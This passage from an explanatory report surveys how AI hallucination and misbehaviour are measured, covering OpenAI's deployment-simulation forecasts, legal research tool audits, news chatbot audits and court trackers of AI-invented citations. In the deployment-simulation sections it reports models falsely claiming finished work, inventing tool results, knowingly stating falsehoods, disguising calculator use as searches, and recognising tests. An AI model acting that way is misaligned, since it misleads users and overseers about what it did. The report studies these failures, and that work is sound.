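Grading errors can't explain most of the gap. HalluHard's judge disagreed with the two students on about 12% of content decisions. Even if every disagreement were a false alarm, the rate for research would still be around 40%. OpenAI's grader would have to miss about 98% of errors to turn a true rate of 38% into 0.8%, and nothing in its comparison with people suggests it misses that many.

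That leaves the questions and the citation rules as the main causes. To separate their effects, someone could ask HalluHard's questions without requesting citations and grade the answers only for truth.

Error rates can be higher on realistic prompts than on a benchmark, so a benchmark rate is not necessarily a worst case. In August 2025, GPT-5 Thinking with browsing got 4.5% of its claims wrong on the ChatGPT prompts, at least four times its rate on LongFact and FActScore, which was no more than 1%. The subjects in those benchmarks may be easier than what users ask about. The graders also differed, so the comparison is rough.

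### Deployment Simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a five-step method for forecasting, before a model is released, how it will behave. They replay recent conversations with the new model and count how often it misbehaves.

1. Take a random sample of users' messages to the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
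2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, using a grading model with fixed instructions. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The fifth step is what makes this more than another benchmark. A developer publishes a number that later traffic can prove wrong.

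Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI's rules prohibit, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and nine are mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

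The forecasts of how often behaviours occur in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were often close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Hard prompts and the previous model's rate

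Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers only prohibited content, but it is built much like the flagged-conversation test for factual errors, so how accurately it forecasts is relevant to hallucination.

Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Part of this gap comes from three cases in which the hard prompts predicted no change because none of the models had produced any extremist content on them. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven.

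The simulation forecast GPT-5.4's exact rates more accurately than the hard prompts did for six of nine kinds of content. Williams and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't a clean test, because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the results.

The other simple forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on the researchers' main measure, an average over all 20. That difference could easily be chance. The researchers had improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. Their original forecasts, made before release, didn't beat the old model's rate either.

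OpenAI emphasises the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For 8 of them, the simulation was closer than a forecast of no change. But selecting these behaviours favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for them. For the nine behaviours that changed less, the simulation was closer for only three. A developer can't know before release which group a behaviour will fall into.

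The simulation is still useful because, unlike a forecast of no change, it can predict a rise. Williams and colleagues also found that searching simulated responses before release would have exposed a new problem, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and they found it in hindsight.

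Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay GPT-5.4's own conversations, the rates should have matched those in production, but some were far off. Changes in what users asked from one model to the next mattered less. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The errors are partly an engineering problem, and OpenAI says it has since fixed one likely cause.

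For a typical behaviour, the production rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI updates its instructions to a model after release, which may explain some of this variation.

### Deliberate falsehoods and ordinary mistakes

None of the 20 behaviours is ordinary factual error. The closest-sounding one, "fabricated facts", covers only cases in which a model presents something as true although its written reasoning indicates that it isn't. A wrong date for a battle doesn't count if nothing in the reasoning indicates that the date is wrong.

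The table shows the behaviours most closely related to hallucination, per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
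| Claims to have done work that it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the jump in invented tool results almost exactly, while a forecast using the old model's rate missed it completely. For the other five behaviours, the old model's rate was the better forecast. The simulation predicted that fabricated facts would fall to less than half their previous rate, but they became more common. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which was about 21 times as common as predicted.

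These rates are also far lower than the rates of factual error. GPT-5.2 knowingly presented something false in about 0.27% of its responses, but 5.8% of its responses to the ChatGPT-like prompts had a major factual error. The tests used different samples and graders, so the ratio isn't exact, but it suggests that the model's reasoning shows no sign of a problem for most of the false statements users see.

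OpenAI now uses the simulation for new releases. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will present uncertain information as certain about 10% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI also warns that its grader for fabricated facts has low precision, so many of the grader's flags are wrong. It couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. The forecasts will lose much of their value if OpenAI keeps changing the simulation before it can check them.

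OpenAI says the method could be applied to any property of a deployed model, including factual accuracy. Such a test wouldn't need a million conversations, because factual errors are common. At an error rate near 6%, a random sample of 2,000 responses would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, not counting grading mistakes.

Web search would be the main difficulty, because a model's accuracy depends on the pages it finds, and those may have changed since the original conversation. If a user asked in March who led a league, a model given the same question in June may find a different answer, and the grader would need to be told which date to use. Williams and colleagues faced a similar problem with coding agents, whose results depend on files and online services. They had another language model imitate the tools. When it had access to the original files, past tool results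 and read-only services, a third model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%. The experiment used OpenAI employees' coding sessions, so it is only indirect evidence that the same approach would work for search.

### Whether models can tell they are being tested

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. To measure this recognition, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also checked how often the model had mentioned in its reasoning how its work would be graded or monitored.

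| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SWE-Bench, coding tasks | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised almost every conventional test, usually from its format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or doing homework.

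None of these evaluations is a hallucination benchmark, but many hallucination benchmarks also look like exams. A model that detects it is being tested could score higher or lower as a result, because it might check its facts more carefully than it would for a user, or it might guess more since exams usually reward guessing.

The evidence that this happens is weaker than the near-perfect recognition rates suggest, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while answering. On AIME, GPT-5.2 reasoned about grading or monitoring in only 1.5% of cases. The effect is probably small for a test of short factual questions, which resembles AIME more than it resembles a test for scheming. Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem in any case.

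### Public conversations from WildChat

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5-series models and compared the results with the rates in production.

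Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat data correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but a weak basis for choosing a model.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the experiment to five OpenAI models. For each kind of misbehaviour, they ranked the models by their rates on WildChat and again by their rates in production. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

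The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out longer tasks. These include fabricated facts and lying about tools, two of the behaviours closest to hallucination. About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations have two or fewer user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Forecasts of concealed uncertainty also became about three times less accurate when the grader couldn't read the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see.

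Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented, high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. One explanation they suggest is that common failings, including hallucination, strongly influence both scores. If so, very different tests can produce similar rankings because both reflect a model's general quality. GPT-5.4 may have favoured models from OpenAI, its own developer, though a second OpenAI judge gave almost the same order.

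### What other companies can learn from ChatGPT's traffic

In all of these studies, OpenAI chose the conversations, built the graders and published the results, and nobody else can repeat the measurements because the data is private. OpenAI has reported some unflattering findings, such as that the new model failed to beat the old model's rate. But outsiders can't check whether the prompts in the factuality tests were as representative as OpenAI says, or why GPT-5 Thinking's rates changed so much between August and December.

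The traffic also leaves out much business use. For the main Deployment Simulation study, Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. They also excluded users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A law firm that uploads contracts and asks for summaries would fall outside the sample, and its main concern, whether a summary is faithful to the contract, isn't among the 20 behaviours.

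OpenAI notes that ChatGPT has browsing on by default, while many API requests don't use it. GPT-5 Thinking's 4.5% error rate on the ChatGPT prompts therefore doesn't apply to a product that uses the model without browsing. Even with browsing, the rate would change with the mix of questions.

A company that already runs a chatbot can replay its own logged conversations in the same way, with its own instructions and documents in place. A company that hasn't launched one yet could use WildChat instead if it is building a general chatbot, but WildChat is of little use if the chatbot's users will mostly ask about insurance claims.

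## Audits of finished products and records of errors in use

Most people use AI through finished products, in which a company has combined a model with things like a search system, a document collection and instructions. Independent researchers have tested several of these products. Courts have recorded more than 2,000 cases in which AI errors reached a judge. Both kinds of evidence are closer to real use than a benchmark, but neither shows how often users encounter errors.

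### The Stanford study of legal research tools

The makers of legal research tools made unusually strong promises about hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at its main rival, Thomson Reuters, said its technology reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these companies' products (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025).

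- **Lexis+ AI** is a LexisNexis chatbot that searches the company's collection of cases, statutes and commentary.
- **Westlaw AI-Assisted Research** is a similar chatbot from Thomson Reuters. It appears to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.
- **Ask Practical Law AI**, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers.

All three use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning they fetch documents and ask a language model to answer from them. For comparison, the researchers also asked GPT-4 the same questions without documents.

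The test had 202 questions of four types.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Should a court dismiss a lawsuit over deaths in a plane crash? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in a given 1994 case? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for blocking the sunlight from solar panels? |

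Forty questions came word for word from bar exam practice material and an existing legal benchmark, and the researchers wrote or adapted the rest. They registered the list publicly before testing the products, so they couldn't choose questions based on which ones the products failed. That makes the set fairer than many stress tests, whose builders keep the items that models get wrong. HalluHard later reused many of the questions.

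### How the researchers graded the answers

People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal. If an answer was correct, they checked whether the cited sources supported it. For example, if a user asked whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, "yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that established the right, was accurate at the time of the study. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, was a hallucination because the case doesn't support the claim. "Yes" with no citation counted as incomplete, as did a refusal.

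To check the grading, another person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.77. It is calculated as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, which these figures put at about 37%. A kappa of 0.77 is good for such complicated answers, but it still leaves roughly one grade in seven open to dispute.

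This definition of hallucination is much stricter than the one LexisNexis used in its advertising, which promised only that linked citations lead to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it linked to a real case by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also be hallucination-free by LexisNexis's standard.

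### Hallucination rates for each product

The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI's was low mainly because it often didn't give a complete answer. When it did, the answer was wrong or wrongly sourced nearly half the time. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4, so retrieval helped, but it didn't eliminate hallucinations. With 202 questions, the margin of error on each hallucination rate is five to seven points, so the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is very unlikely to be due to chance.

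Westlaw's rate may be higher partly because its answers were longer, which leaves more room for at least one mistake. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that they averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI's errors were spread evenly through its text, answers as long as Westlaw's would have raised its rate from 17% to about 26%, so length could explain roughly half the gap.

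The products did best on false-premise questions, the type most obviously designed to trick them, though the grading was a little easier there because a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct. They did worse on ordinary legal research and on questions about a particular place or time, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work. A test with only trick questions would have made these products look better than they were.

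### Where the errors came from

The three products show users which documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare those documents with the answers and look for likely causes of the hallucinations. The table gives the share of each product's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. Some hallucinations had more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
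|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the most relevant documents | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's errors came most often from its search. For example, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different idea with a similar name. Westlaw more often found useful documents but misinterpreted them. In one answer, it stated that a court had recognised the intellectual property rights of players in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game.

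Many errors involved law that was no longer in force. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as valid and cited the case that had overturned it as support. Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product was hiding citations that Westlaw's database marks as bad law. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers made claims based on overturned cases harder to check, and a test of GPT-4 alone would not have found the problem because it came from the software around the model.

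### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, didn't include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a kind of research it wasn't meant for. The researchers replied that they had asked for the Westlaw product several times and been refused. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and the Westlaw product hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

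LexisNexis said that nobody from the study had contacted it, that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April. Magesh and colleagues accept that their results don't cover that version. LexisNexis also used the study in its marketing, advertising in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

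Thomson Reuters responded to the new results by saying its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". According to the company's description, quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the tests used hundreds of real-world questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements.

The treatment of incomplete answers alone can't explain the gap between the two accuracy figures, 90% and 42%. Even if every incomplete answer counted as accurate, Westlaw's score in the Stanford study would be only 67%. Thomson Reuters must have used easier questions, more lenient grading or both. Easier questions would be reasonable if they match what customers ask, but outsiders can't check that without the company's data.

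Magesh and colleagues made their test difficult because lawyers most need research help with difficult questions, and because the companies had claimed to have solved hallucination. They don't claim that their questions are typical, and they note that only the companies know what customers ask. Their hallucination rates are therefore not estimates of how often customers see errors. The study is strong evidence against the claim that these products were hallucination-free, but much weaker evidence about how many errors a law firm would have seen in a typical week.

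The rates are also old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against applying them to current products because both companies have since released new ones, including Westlaw's CoCounsel in August 2025.

### A follow-up in 2026

The closest thing to a repeat is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), from the same Stanford group. It tested features that Westlaw and LexisNexis advertise as saving days or weeks of work by comparing the laws of all 50 US states. The 1,647 yes/no questions were about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The answer key came from a comparison that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend six months compiling each year.

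| System | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" cases it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best ordinary RAG system from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA, the Stanford group's own tool | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw did only slightly better than answering "yes" every time, and half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI instead missed most of the laws it was supposed to find. A lawyer would probably notice a wrong "yes" when checking the cited statute, but a missing state is harder to notice because there is nothing to check.

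Westlaw's poor result may come partly from its limit of 300 characters per question, which forced the researchers to cut most of the background information. LexisNexis allows 5,000. This difference makes the comparison between models less fair, but Westlaw's customers face the same limit.

Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how many states the researchers asked about at once. When they repeated 24 questions for three states at a time instead of all 50, half the answers changed. Accuracy rose from 66% to 83%, but with only 24 questions, that is a difference of about four answers.

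The answer key also had serious errors. The researchers checked 181 cases in which STARA had apparently answered "yes" wrongly, and in 135 of them STARA was right and the government lawyers had missed the law. Correcting these raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers didn't fully rescore the commercial products, so the 92% isn't comparable with the other figures in the table. A corrected key would probably raise Westlaw's score by a few points, since it answers "yes" so often. It could lower Lexis+ AI's score, because some of its "no" answers that now count as correct would become wrong.

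Westlaw's 58% doesn't show improvement over the 42% from 2024, because the two studies tested different features and random guessing would get about half the answers right on the yes/no test.

### News, travel and medical questions

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, audited how the general chatbots ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The audit covered more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages and 18 countries, according to TechRadar's *Think you can trust ChatGPT and Gemini to give you the news?*. About 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.

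The first two columns of figures below come from Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). The last column shows the difference between them.

| Product | Any significant problem | Problem with sources | Other problems only, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 4% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 22% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 15% |

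Gemini looks by far the worst, but nearly all of its bad answers had a sourcing problem, which could mean that it gave no source. An accurate answer without a source counts as a failure here, although it wouldn't be a hallucination under most definitions. Many of Gemini's answers may also have had factual errors, so the 4% is a minimum. These figures don't show which product got the most facts wrong, and the 45% is not a hallucination rate.

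An earlier BBC test found significant problems in 51% of answers. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that 45 BBC journalists graded answers to 100 questions in December 2024. The fall from 51% to 45% in the later audit is weak evidence of progress, because that audit covered many more languages and countries. The first test also had about 400 answers, which gives a margin of error of around five points.

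Language can greatly affect what a product finds. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), used news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia came first. The chatbots also did worse in Hindi. A company that tests its product only in English could easily miss this kind of failure.

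How a company presents its AI also matters, so a good result for its chatbot may not apply to its search page. In a 2026 test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

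Some audits focus on advice that could cost people money or affect their health. The consumer group Which? found that Copilot wrongly promised a full refund for any cancelled or delayed flight. ChatGPT said that travel insurance was compulsory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries, which isn't true for UK residents, who don't need a visa. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic", a label that can cover bad advice as well as false statements.

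None of this applies directly to software that writes a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. Such a product needs a test that compares each note with what the doctor and patient said. Magesh and colleagues similarly argue that, for tools that summarise documents, faithfulness to the document matters more than general factual accuracy.

### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, whereas most audits use each question only once. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which Full Fact published in October 2026, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

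Full Fact's staff graded the answers on whether they were accurate, up to date, consistent, open about sources and uncertainty, and balanced on political questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the most sensitive questions. The failures were mostly less dramatic, such as giving old figures as current, missing a change in policy, or presenting a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland often have different rules.

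Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies. Testing each question only once can easily miss these. Daily testing doesn't show why an answer changed, though. The company may have updated the model, the search may have returned a different page, or the model may have worded its answer differently by chance. Asking each question several times on the same day would help separate chance from the other two causes.

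Twenty-two questions are enough to find problems like these, but not to rank the chatbots, however many times Full Fact repeats them.

### The tracker of court cases

Unlike audits, which search for errors, incident records contain errors that somebody noticed after they had reached the outside world. The best-known is a public database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris.

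One of the first cases in it was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge punished two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases since then have involved people representing themselves.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-generated false material, usually an invented citation. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions when the use of AI is likely but unconfirmed. The tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 UK cases in October 2026, but it counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

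| Date | Cases in Charlotin's database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The first two figures come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the third from a blog post by the legal software company Vaquill (2026). According to that post, 1,492 of the cases are American. The database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and five a day after that.

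eDiscovery Today considers whether people are simply getting better at finding cases, but doubts it, asking why more cases from earlier years haven't turned up. Later figures suggest that some have. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives a total of 2,203 for a public tracker, almost certainly the same one, and dates 1,264 of the cases to 2026. That leaves 939 from earlier years, although the database had only 690 in mid-December 2025. A few dozen of the extra 249 probably date from the last two weeks of that year. Most of the rest must be older cases that Charlotin added later. Even so, more than half of all the recorded cases are from 2026, so late discovery explains only a small part of the growth.

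### Why a count of cases isn't a rate

The number of recorded cases depends on several things besides how often AI makes mistakes:

$$R = U\,h\,(1 - v)\,d$$

Here $R$ is the number of recorded cases, $U$ is the number of court filings that people prepare with AI, and $h$ is the share of those drafts that contain a serious error. $v$ is the share of bad drafts that someone corrects before filing, and $d$ is the share of the remaining errors that a court notices and writes about.

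Very different situations can produce the same number of recorded cases. Suppose people prepare 100,000 filings with AI, 10% of the drafts contain an error, people correct half of those drafts, and courts record 20% of the rest. The result is 1,000 cases. A million filings with an error rate of 2% would also produce 1,000 cases if people corrected half of the faulty drafts and courts recorded 10% of the rest. Both sets of numbers are invented, but no one knows the real ones well enough to say which set is closer.

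AI use is growing, so the number of hallucination cases could rise even if the tools were improving. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students and graduates in summer jobs at firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Stanford researchers have begun to estimate how many court filings involve AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of four state courts that used known hallucination cases to calibrate its AI-text detectors. A notice accompanying Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties showed signs of AI use. That share is uncertain because detectors make mistakes.

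Courts also notice some errors much more easily than others. The other side can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking it up, but someone has to read a real case closely to notice that a lawyer has misdescribed it. Invented cases are therefore probably overrepresented in the database relative to misdescribed real ones.

For the same reason, the database can't show that specialist legal products are safer than general chatbots. Afane and colleagues note that most reported incidents involve consumer chatbots. But far more people, including most people without a lawyer, have access to these chatbots, which may also make the kind of error that is easiest to catch.

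### What individual cases can show

In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer whose briefs had been prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to the passages that LLRX quotes, the briefs cited real cases, but some of the quotations were false and some of the arguments were misleading. The lawyer had left the checking to staff. This one case is enough to show that a modern tool connected to a professional legal database can contribute to false quotations in court, but it does not show how often that happens.

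Legal cases also show the consequences of errors for people who use these products and companies that run them. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that appellate courts have ordered fees and fines and referred lawyers to their regulators. A Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because of what its chatbot had told a customer, a case that Magesh and colleagues cite as a warning to makers of legal AI. A benchmark penalizes every wrong answer equally, whether it would be harmless or lead to a lawsuit.

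Records of errors in use can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Full Fact has documented Grok misidentifying footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv, and wrongly dating a police video of a London rally to 2020. A test builder could turn these errors into questions about where and when a video was filmed.

### How these failures compare with those in stress tests

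The table compares the failures found in products and court cases with the tests that look for them.

| Failure | Where it appeared | Tests that look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Court filings | HalluHard |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Legal research tools, *Farris* | HalluHard, the Stanford study |
| Accepting a false premise | Rare in the legal tools | HaloQuest, HalluLens, the Stanford study |
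| Outdated information | Legal tools, Full Fact's chatbots | The Stanford study, Full Fact |
| Rule from the wrong place | Legal tools, Full Fact's chatbots | The Stanford study, Full Fact |
| Relevant document not found | Mainly Lexis+ AI | The Stanford study, indirectly |
| Something important left out | Lexis+ AI's comparison of state laws | Afane and colleagues' test |
| Nobody checked the answer | *Farris*, many court filings | None of these |

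Stress tests cover the first two failures well, and both have appeared in court. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should also check whether a source has authority in the right court, on the right date and for the particular claim. That check would catch the overturned cases that Lexis+ AI cited.

Outdated information is the most obvious gap. Users of a legal or government service need the current rule, but many benchmarks deliberately avoid questions whose answers change because such questions are hard to grade. HalluLens also excludes outdated information from its definition of hallucination.

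A benchmark that gives the model the right document also misses retrieval failures, because it doesn't test whether the product would have found that document. A company can test this separately by choosing questions for which it knows the right document and counting how often the product retrieves it.

Most hallucination rates count only false statements, not omissions. By that measure, a product that correctly lists 15 of the 38 states with a certain rule has a hallucination rate of 0%. Counting omissions requires a complete answer key, which the government lawyers' comparison shows is difficult to make.

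Testing whether people catch errors is harder still. The law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half trying out an AI product, according to Stanford HAI, but didn't produce firm measurements of the time it saved because checking the answers took so much work. A company could give staff ordinary assignments with the product, include some answers with known errors, and count how many of those errors reach the final documents. Suppose the product makes an error in 10% of drafts. If staff catch 80% of the errors, 2% of the finished documents will contain one, but if they catch only 20%, 8% will.

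## Using benchmark scores to approve or certify a system

Vendors, auditors and buyers use hallucination scores to support different claims. A vendor usually cites a score to show that its product rarely makes mistakes. An auditor may only be confirming that the vendor ran the test properly. A buyer who approves the product based on the vendor's claim or the auditor's confirmation is also assuming that it will make few enough mistakes with the buyer's own customers.

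### From a score to an approval

Suppose an insurer is considering a chatbot for its helpdesk. The vendor points out that only 0.8% of the underlying model's factual claims were wrong in its developer's tests. Several conditions must hold before the insurer can infer much from that figure about how accurate the chatbot would be at the helpdesk.

The tested model has to be the one in the product, at the same settings. A vendor may save money by using a smaller version or less reasoning, which can matter a lot, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra in Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions.

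The test also has to include the rest of the system, meaning the document search, the instructions, and any filters or staff checks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, made this point to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's July 2026 *Response to Consultation* argues that neither an assessment of the model alone nor a certificate held by its developer can establish whether a particular deployment has the right controls. AIUC sells assessments of whole systems, so it has an interest in the argument, but the Stanford audit of legal research tools suggests that it is right, because some errors there seemed to come from the software around the model.

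The test questions have to resemble those the insurer's customers will ask. The 0.8% figure came from prompts like those people type into ChatGPT, answered with web search. The insurer's customers will ask about exclusions in policies that may not be on the web.

The grader has to be accurate when errors are rare. If it misses half the errors, a true error rate of 1.6% looks like 0.8%. A grader that checks claims against the web also can't verify whether a customer's insurance policy covers a burst pipe.

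Finally, the result has to hold after updates to the model, the instructions and the policy documents, and an insurer may not hear about every update.

A buyer can fix some of these problems without restarting the evaluation. For example, if the vendor tested the complete product but used the wrong questions, the insurer only needs to supply better ones.

### The Pieces settlement

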